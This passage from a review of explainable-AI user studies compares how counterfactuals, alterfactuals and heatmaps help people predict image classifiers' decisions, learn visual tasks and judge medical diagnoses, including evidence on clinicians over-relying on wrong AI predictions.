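The prediction task has a more serious problem, because a counterfactual can reveal the decision it explains. The edited image shows clearer lungs if the classifier predicts pneumonia and more haze if it predicts healthy lungs. A participant could move the slider, see the lungs clear, and answer "pneumonia" without knowing what the classifier relies on. This rule works even for X-rays that the classifier gets wrong. A tutorial had explained the images beforehand, and the feedback after each answer would have confirmed the rule within a few X-rays.

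The heatmaps revealed much less about the classifier's decision. Mertes and colleagues had removed the negative relevance values because they confused people in the pilot tests, and a map of positive relevance can highlight the lungs for either decision. The counterfactual group may therefore have done better partly because they could read the decision off the image. The experiment can't show how much this helped, because participants never had to predict a decision without seeing an explanation.

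Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoid the problem by showing explanations only while people are learning. Participants study images with the classifier's decisions and the explanations, then predict its decisions on new images without explanations. For the invented X-ray classifier, a good test image would show a hazy lung without a hospital mark, because only someone who had learned that the classifier needs the mark would predict "no pneumonia".

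The X-ray experiment also had no group that worked without explanations, so it does not show whether the counterfactuals helped people, the heatmaps misled them, or both.

### Adding a group without explanations

The same research group included such a control in a later experiment. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, explained a classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers in small grey photographs. They compared counterfactuals with a new kind of explanation, the alterfactual, which changes an image as much as possible without affecting the decision:

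$$\max_{a}\; d(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,B)=d(x,B)\quad\text{and}\quad M(a)=M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $a$ the alterfactual, $B$ the decision boundary and $M$ the classifier's decision. An alterfactual of the invented X-ray might make the shoulder much brighter while the score stays at 3, which would show that the shoulder doesn't matter. A counterfactual can't rule out features in this way.

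The researchers divided 131 participants into four groups, who saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both, or neither. Each person predicted the classifier's decision on eight shoes, half of which it had misclassified. Compared with no explanation, alterfactuals alone improved the predictions by 0.79 standard deviations, and the two kinds together improved them by 0.97. These two groups also did significantly better than the group that saw only counterfactuals.

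Mertes and colleagues don't report a significant advantage for counterfactuals over no explanation. Alterfactuals beat counterfactuals by 0.51 standard deviations and no explanation by 0.79, which puts counterfactuals about 0.28 ahead of no explanation. With about 33 people in each group, an experiment has only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect that small. The result is compatible with a modest benefit, but makes it harder to attribute the whole gap in the X-ray experiment to the counterfactuals.

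These participants also saw the explanations while they made their predictions, so the positive result for alterfactuals may have the same flaw. The generator learned to make each alterfactual resemble the class the classifier chose. If the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual would tend to look like a boot, and a participant could predict the classifier's answer by naming what the image showed. A counterfactual resembles the other class, so inferring the classifier's choice from it takes an extra step.

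People also know much more about shoes than about X-rays. The four groups did not differ significantly in how well they identified the features that mattered to the classifier, and even the group without explanations did this well. Counterfactuals may help more when people know little about the subject, but neither experiment tested this directly.

### Finding the features a classifier uses

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, asked participants which features a classifier uses, a question that didn't give away the answer. Their program, Two4Two, draws two imaginary animals made of blocks: Peeky, whose legs point inward, and Stretchy, whose legs point outward. Participants had never seen these animals before, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew.

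Where the leg position was ambiguous, the researchers made more of the Stretchies red and more of the Peekies blue, so that colour helped indicate the class. Block shape also correlated with the class, but only where the legs already made the class clear. Background colour and posture were random.

The program can redraw an animal with only one attribute changed, so the researchers could measure how the trained classifier responded to each attribute. The last column shows how well the change in an attribute predicts the change in the classifier's score, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

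| Attribute changed | Decisions flipped (%) | Median change in score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7 | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1 | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9 | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.006 |

They preregistered the main experiment, which means that they fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. Of the 240 people who completed it, they excluded 48 who had copied their written answers or seriously misunderstood the task. The remaining 192 had seen one of three explanations:

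- **Counterfactuals:** each row showed one animal changing step by step from one class to the other. The classifier was an invertible network and produced these images itself.
- **Plain grid:** fifty ordinary images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score.
- **Concepts:** groups of images with highlighted regions, each group representing a pattern that an algorithm had found inside the network.

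Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Plain grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background colour | irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
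| Posture | irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Sixt and colleagues expected counterfactuals to beat the grid, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). The differences in leg position, colour and background were significant, but the researchers had not preregistered those comparisons. The grid is a demanding and realistic standard because a developer could make one for any classifier in minutes.

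The written answers suggest why counterfactuals helped with colour. Many people who saw the grid expected a relevant feature to match the class every time, so when they found both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, they decided colour was irrelevant. A counterfactual shows the same animal turning redder as it becomes a Stretchy, so people can see the tendency in a single row.

The counterfactuals did worse on the background because they changed it slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position changed by an average of 0.66 along a row, and the background by 0.045. Of the participants who mentioned the background, 29 noticed no change and correctly called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of those concluded that the classifier used the background.

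Those twelve participants were right that the classifier responds to the background. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of decisions, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, and it moved the score almost as much. The researchers counted the background as irrelevant because changing it was as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The participants couldn't tell this from a few rows of images.

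The concept group did worse than guessing. More than 80% of its participants called the background relevant, and fewer than half called the legs relevant. Several complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether it marked colour, shape or rotation. A heatmap would have the same problem, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues designed Two4Two partly to expose this problem. But the experiment had no heatmap group, and the concepts were only weakly correlated with the classifier's score, so the concept group's poor results don't show how a good attribution map would have done.

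### Learning from heatmaps

Several experiments have tested whether people learn anything from heatmaps that they can apply to images shown without them. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in fourteen photographs. For each photograph, participants saw twelve similar examples with the network's decisions. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

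People who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the decisions correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of fourteen. Showing the network's numerical scores had no significant effect.

The participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted the outcome correctly for 79% of the objects that the network recognised, but only 37% of those it missed. They expected it to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in only 43%. The experiment couldn't fully separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of the particular photographs, but it suggests that people overestimate a classifier on hard images.

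The maps also changed what people noticed. Local features such as legs, ears and outlines made up 84% of the features mentioned by participants with maps, compared with 55% for those without. People without maps mentioned background and colour more often. Attention to local features helps if the classifier relies on legs, but a map could draw attention away from a cause with no particular location, such as poor lighting.

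### When heatmaps help

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on three tasks with 1,150 online participants. One classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. A second identified the family of a leaf, which most people can't do. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants had three learning sessions of five images each. After each session, they predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new images without an attribution map.

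The researchers measure usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who learned from $K$ images with explanations by that of people who learned from the same images without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction without explanations})}$$

After the first session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps of the wolves and huskies correctly predicted 77.6% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen no maps, a ratio of 1.39. The table combines all three sessions. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

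| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. The last row is a control, included in case any coloured map makes people pay closer attention. Its map shows what would stand out to a human eye, whatever the classifier uses, and it didn't help.

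Heatmaps worked well for the wolves and huskies, where people only had to notice that the highlighted area was background, but they didn't work for the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is again because a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. Someone who sees highlighted ears on both kinds of fox doesn't learn whether the classifier responds to longer ears, paler ears or a different outline. They also found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation.

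A counterfactual could supply the missing information by showing how the ears would have to change, but Colin and colleagues didn't test counterfactuals. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on these experiments, uses concept-based explanations instead. Its method, CRAFT, extracts the visual patterns a network uses and estimates how important each one is. The Two4Two results are a reason for caution about this approach, although they concern a different concept method.

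### When the heatmap contains the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to find out how much heatmaps could help at best. Alongside SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, they showed people artificial "oracle" maps, drawn so that most images with the same correct answer had the same pattern of highlighting. Anyone who worked out which pattern went with which answer could answer nearly every question correctly.

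All the participants had experience with machine learning. In one task, they decided which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's decision. Some participants saw maps only with the 32 training examples, and others also saw them with the test questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

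| Explanation | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

No map made a significant difference. Im and colleagues stress that their sample was small, and each average has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The oracle result is still informative, because people who were shown the answer got a quarter of the questions wrong in one task and a third in the other.

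An explanation that contains the answer therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions. People have to recognise how the answer is encoded, and these participants interpreted the oracle maps in many different ways. The encoding in the *GANterfactual* images is much easier to recognise, because lungs visibly clear or cloud over and the tutorial explained what that meant. So the oracle result only slightly weakens the objection to the X-ray experiment.

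The participants' written descriptions show that maps can help people notice some patterns and miss others. With the oracle maps, 42% of people noticed that one model mistook cars and other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those without maps. But in the blurring task, 83% of people without maps noticed the simple rule that blurring didn't change the model's decision if the model had found no bus or train. Only 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps mentioned it. One person who saw these maps thought the model was looking for streaks of similar colour. These percentages come from small groups, but they suggest people may study each map so closely that they miss a pattern in the decisions.

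### Do better faithfulness scores mean more useful maps?

Faithfulness scores do not appear to predict how much people learn from explanations, so they cannot replace user studies. Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of explanation methods with their scores on the deletion test, a measure of faithfulness, and found at best a weak relationship, possibly an inverse one. In the wolf-versus-husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods scored among the best on that test.

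*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with more measures. The participants, 166 graduates in information technology, saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backprop for twelve classes of everyday photographs. For each class, they studied three images and their maps, then estimated how often the classifier recognised that class and predicted which of six further images it would get right.

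Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps misjudged the classifier's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average. The error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backprop and 3.2 points larger with LIME. Both differences are significant but small. There was no comparison group without maps, so the results don't show whether any of the three methods helped.

Guided Backprop nevertheless did best on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion, where it scored 0.069 against 0.127 for Grad-CAM. Its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, so a map can score well on deletion even if it depends little on what the network has learned.

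Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. For Guided Backprop and LIME, estimates were better for classes with better deletion scores. But for LIME, estimates were worse for classes with better insertion scores, and for both LIME and Grad-CAM, they were worse for classes whose maps were more stable under small changes to the image. Each analysis compares only twelve classes, so a few classes that are hard to judge for other reasons could produce such patterns.

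Faithfulness still matters, but an accurate map can be too intricate to learn from. Colin and colleagues found that simpler maps were more useful on the wolf and husky images. A deletion score measures how well a map ranks the pixels of one image, whereas participants have to work out a rule that also holds for other images.

### Satisfaction and trust

People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to how well they understand the classifier. In the X-ray experiment, people in the LIME group made far worse predictions than those in the counterfactual group, but did not trust the classifier significantly less. In the shoe experiment, people predicted better with alterfactuals, but average satisfaction was between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for all three kinds of explanation. Kares and colleagues found no significant differences in satisfaction or trust between the three kinds of map they tested.

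Asking people whether they would use a classifier is also a poor test of whether they understand it. In pilot tests for the Two4Two experiment, participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so Sixt and colleagues asked about the relevance of specific features instead.

Researchers still use ratings to compare methods. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps from networks trained in three different ways. They judged whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The students didn't have to predict anything, so the ratings show only which maps they found convincing.

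### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

In studies by Delaney and colleagues, people who corrected misclassified images of handwritten digits and simple doodles made larger changes than necessary, bringing the images closer to typical members of the other class. The researchers compared these edits with the output of four computer methods. Min-Edit searches only for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision. The other three also use a model of real images to keep the result realistic, and one of them, VLK, moves the image towards typical members of the other class.

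Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble typical images. Their comparison shows what people produce when asked for an explanation, but not whether people would learn more about a classifier from large edits than from small ones.

The *GANterfactual* images are large edits. Mertes and colleagues wanted changes that non-experts could see, so they trained the generators to make the classifier certain of the opposite decision, rather than to move the image just past the decision boundary. The large advantage in the X-ray experiment therefore may not apply to methods that keep the change as small as possible. Mertes and colleagues also warn that experts might find such strong edits exaggerated and need images closer to the boundary.

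## Do the explanations help people learn a visual task or judge a diagnosis?

Understanding a classifier is different from learning the task it performs. A medical student wants to know what pneumonia looks like, and a radiologist wants to know whether a particular patient has it. An accurate explanation of a flawed classifier can mislead them both. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) edited healthy chest X-rays until a classifier classified them as showing an enlarged heart. Some edits widened the heart, which is the main sign of the condition, but one added a pacemaker. The researchers think the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. A developer would want to know this, but a student who took the image as a lesson would learn to look for a treatment instead of signs of the disease.

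An unfaithful image can also teach something true. If only the hospital mark caused the classifier's decision but a generator clears the haze from the invented X-ray, the edited image still correctly shows what a clear lung looks like. Experiments on teaching and diagnosis test whether people get more answers right, so they can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Their results also depend on how good the classifier is.

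### Telling two birds apart

Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students in machine learning to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. In each session, a student sorted nine training photographs into two species, with an example of each on the screen, and then classified five new photographs from memory. Students received feedback only when they answered wrongly in training. Some were just told that they were wrong. Others also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap of the bird or the region-swapping method's outlines, with one region marked on that bird and one on a bird of the other species.

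Students who saw the outlines classified 78.77% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 74.29% for Grad-CAM and 71.09% for no explanation. Goyal and colleagues report 87% confidence that the outlines were better than no explanation, below the usual standard of 95%, and only 51% confidence that they were better than Grad-CAM. The lead over Grad-CAM is about a fifth of a question on a five-question test. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the outlines and 61.7% without them, but the follow-up didn't include Grad-CAM.

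The design may have hidden a real difference, because a student who made few mistakes in training saw few explanations. The outlines were also hard to use because they marked the same body part on both birds only 20% of the time, so a student often had to compare, say, one bird's neck with the other's wing. But the outlines came with a photograph of the other species in a similar pose, which could have helped students even without the outlines.

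### Lessons from generated images

Newer methods can show the same animal turning into the other species. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, describe each image by a list of numbers $c$ from the image model CLIP. They average these lists over each of two classes and shift the image's list by the difference between the averages:

$$\hat{c}=c+\omega\,(\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{original}})$$

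The number $\omega$ sets the strength of the edit. A diffusion model then redraws the image from $\hat{c}$, starting from noise computed from the original, so that most individual details stay the same.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks. One was to distinguish monarch butterflies from viceroys, which look almost alike. The other was to distinguish simulated images of black holes whose surrounding gas follows one of two magnetic regimes. Astronomers had no established way to describe in words how these two kinds of image differ. Three groups of ten people each studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. The table shows their average accuracy in per cent.

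| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of both classes | 78.6 | 61.6 |
| Videos from the best rival method | 77.2 | 62.8 |
| DIFFusion videos | 90.8 | 87.8 |

The DIFFusion group did significantly better than the group with real images on both tasks (p = 0.016 and p = 0.004). Videos from the rival methods made almost no difference, so watching one image turn into another is not enough to help people learn. For the butterflies, the rival methods missed the black line across the viceroy's wing, which is one of the best ways to recognise it.

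These gains are much larger than the one Goyal and colleagues found, but the tasks differ and nobody in the 2025 experiment saw a heatmap. The videos also show how two collections of images differ on average, not how a classifier decides, and some of those differences have nothing to do with the subject. For two species of grass, one from dry places and one from humid places, the edits changed the background more than the plant. Someone who studied those videos would learn to recognise the landscape, and would still score well on test photographs from the same collection. Testing them on photographs of each grass in unusual surroundings would reveal the mistake.

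Researchers are starting to try this kind of teaching in medicine. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, participants see a real X-ray that is healthy or shows pneumonia or pleural effusion. They then choose between two generated X-rays of the same patient, one for each of the other two conditions. Participants complete the baseline diagnostic task before this exercise, so their scores can't measure what they learned from it.

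### Two radiologists and 240 X-rays

Radiologists already know what disease looks like, but they need to decide whether to accept a classifier's prediction. A good explanation should make them more confident in correct predictions and less confident in incorrect ones.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested this with two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the same experiment with more detail on individual findings. The classifier had reported one of six findings on each of 240 X-rays, and half of these predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with three heatmaps (a plain gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) and once with a looping animation that gradually removed the features behind the prediction, along with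 a heatmap of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher their ratings were with the animation.

| Finding | Correct predictions | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

Over all six findings, the increase for correct predictions was significant (p = 0.01) and the increase for false positives was not (p = 0.57). This doesn't establish that the animation helped the radiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The two increases differ by 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the ratings are independent. The results for mass and atelectasis look better, but they are the best two of six, and each is based on only 40 ratings.

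The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass. In one example, an animation exposed this error by shrinking the port, so the radiologist could see that there was no mass. One of the radiologists also suspected that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) because it had detected a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The same radiologist thought both kinds of explanation did badly on pneumothorax.

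Results from two readers can show that such cases occur and suggest what a larger study should look for, but they can't show how radiologists in general would respond. The p-value for correct predictions is based on about 240 pairs of ratings, all from the same two people. One reader's initials match those of a co-author, Evan Zucker, who would have known which method the team had invented. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence in false positives and took the result as a warning about overconfidence, although they note that some X-rays may have been mislabeled.

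### Twelve radiology residents

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, compared four conditions with twelve doctors training to become radiologists. For each of six X-rays, the doctors first decided whether the heart was enlarged. They then saw the classifier's decision with no explanation, followed in random order by a heatmap, a CycleGAN video and a video from the researchers' own counterfactual method. For each of the four conditions, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood the AI's assessment.

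The average was 3.72 for the counterfactual video, 3.31 for the heatmap, 3.24 for CycleGAN and 3.14 for no explanation. Only the difference between the counterfactual video and no explanation was significant. When asked which explanation had helped most, residents chose the counterfactual video in 57% of the responses.

Their comments suggest why. Radiologists recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest. Several residents objected that nobody could judge the heart's size from the heatmaps, which highlighted parts of the heart but not its border. The counterfactual video showed the border moving.

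The comments also show that a rating of understanding can mean little. Some residents who had seen no explanation said they understood the decision because it was correct, or because they assumed the AI had measured the heart as they would. In 17 comments on the counterfactual videos, residents mentioned changes in brightness or other features unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses these features as shortcuts. But residents made just as many such comments about the CycleGAN videos, which don't depend on the classifier, so the generators may have introduced the changes. The study didn't measure whether any explanation improved diagnoses.

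### Geneticists diagnosing from faces

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to examine photographs of 18 children and decide whether each child had one of five genetic syndromes or none. The geneticists answered once on their own and again after seeing the AI's prediction. Thirteen of them also saw a heatmap of the face and scores for the relevance of the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about twelve children and wrong about six.

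| Change after seeing the AI's output | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right (percentage points) | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Accuracy, AI wrong (percentage points) | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The heatmaps did not significantly improve accuracy. When the AI was wrong, a net of about one-fifth of the answers in both groups changed from correct to incorrect. The AI helped on average only because it was right for two-thirds of the children. Based on these figures, if it had been right for half, both groups would have done slightly worse than without it.

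The heatmap had a slightly better effect on confidence. With the heatmap, confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when the AI was wrong, as it should with a good explanation. But the differences are small compared with the variation between people, and the geneticists who felt less sure still gave the wrong answer about as often.

One photograph suggests why a heatmap may not help even when it highlights relevant evidence. The child in it had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI predicted a different syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can look distinctive in Kabuki syndrome. An expert who reviewed the case thought many clinicians might not know this and that the highlighting might have distracted them. The group with heatmaps lost more correct answers on this photograph than the group without.

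The geneticists rated the heatmaps as unhelpful, giving them an average of −0.44 on a scale from −2 to 2, while they gave the AI's predictions 0.54. Sümer and colleagues didn't test counterfactual faces. They point to the better results for counterfactuals in the *GANterfactual* experiment, which two of them had worked on, but they consider diagnosing pneumonia, the task in that experiment, much simpler than diagnosing rare syndromes.

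### What cardiac imaging experts said

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets clinicians choose which part of a heart scan to change. It divides the scan into anatomical parts, such as the left ventricle's cavity and its muscular wall. The user replaces one or more parts with those of another patient and checks whether the classifier's decision changes. Guo and colleagues showed the program to a paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist who works on cardiac imaging, in three meetings of about an hour each.

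The data scientist and the cardiologist both found the method easier to interpret than many existing ones. The data scientist had used Grad-CAM and thought it required more technical knowledge. The cardiologist liked being able to ask medical questions, such as what would happen if a patient had a thick left ventricle and a normal right one. He added that failed edits can also be useful, because if no replacement heart changes the decision, the classifier may be relying on fat in the chest wall or the abdomen.

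But the cardiologist found some of the edited scans anatomically impossible. The wall of the left ventricle surrounds its cavity, so replacing one has to change the other. This makes one result hard to interpret. The classifier predicts high blood pressure, which thickens the wall, but replacing the wall alone never changed its prediction. The classifier might not use the wall, or the replacement might not have worked properly. Guo and colleagues favour the second explanation.

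The classifier was also weak, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Even a doctor who learned from a flawless counterfactual how this classifier decides could still have little reason to follow its advice.

### When the AI is wrong

Doctors can defer to a wrong prediction even without a persuasive image to support it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures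 directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

An explanation could make this worse if people treat it as a sign that the AI is competent and don't examine what it shows. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that this happens, and cites an experiment in which people coped best with a model's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. The physicians preferred a box around the abnormality together with a written report. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, but that figure alone doesn't show how many would have trusted them without an explanation.

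It is still unclear whether heatmaps or counterfactuals cause more over-reliance. The experiment with two radiologists compared them directly on wrong predictions, and the animations raised confidence by only 0.04 points. If the ratings are independent, an increase of more than about 0.2 is unlikely, but this applies only to those two readers. Guo and colleagues cite a study of clinical decisions from tabular data in which counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs and did better than saliency explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which also didn't use images, found that ordinary counterfactuals didn't significantly increase people's reliance on an AI. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance only when participants could see all the relevant information, and more reliance is an improvement only when the AI is right.

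The type of mistake the classifier makes probably matters more than the format of the explanation. On a false positive, a counterfactual program has to remove signs of a disease the patient doesn't have. If the classifier has mistaken a port for a mass, the radiologist can see the port shrink and reject the prediction. If the classifier has reacted to healthy lung that looks slightly dense, the program will clear that part of the lung, and the change will look like disease disappearing. A heatmap has the same weakness, because it will highlight a place where the disease could plausibly be.

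*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reaches a more favorable conclusion about counterfactuals. It groups them with methods that present similar cases or contrasting explanations, and reports that this group had the most consistently positive results, in eleven studies. But the study it calls the strongest, the *GANterfactual* experiment, tested almost only lay people. The review also omits that the experiment's advantage in trust over LIME was not significant.

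In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, the evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments that made doctors compare alternatives. In one, ten participants saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the AI's reliability. In another, 16 participants saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap and also became more accurate, especially the specialists. The paper recommends also requiring users to answer a question, such as why the AI's recommendation might be wrong, before they can accept it.
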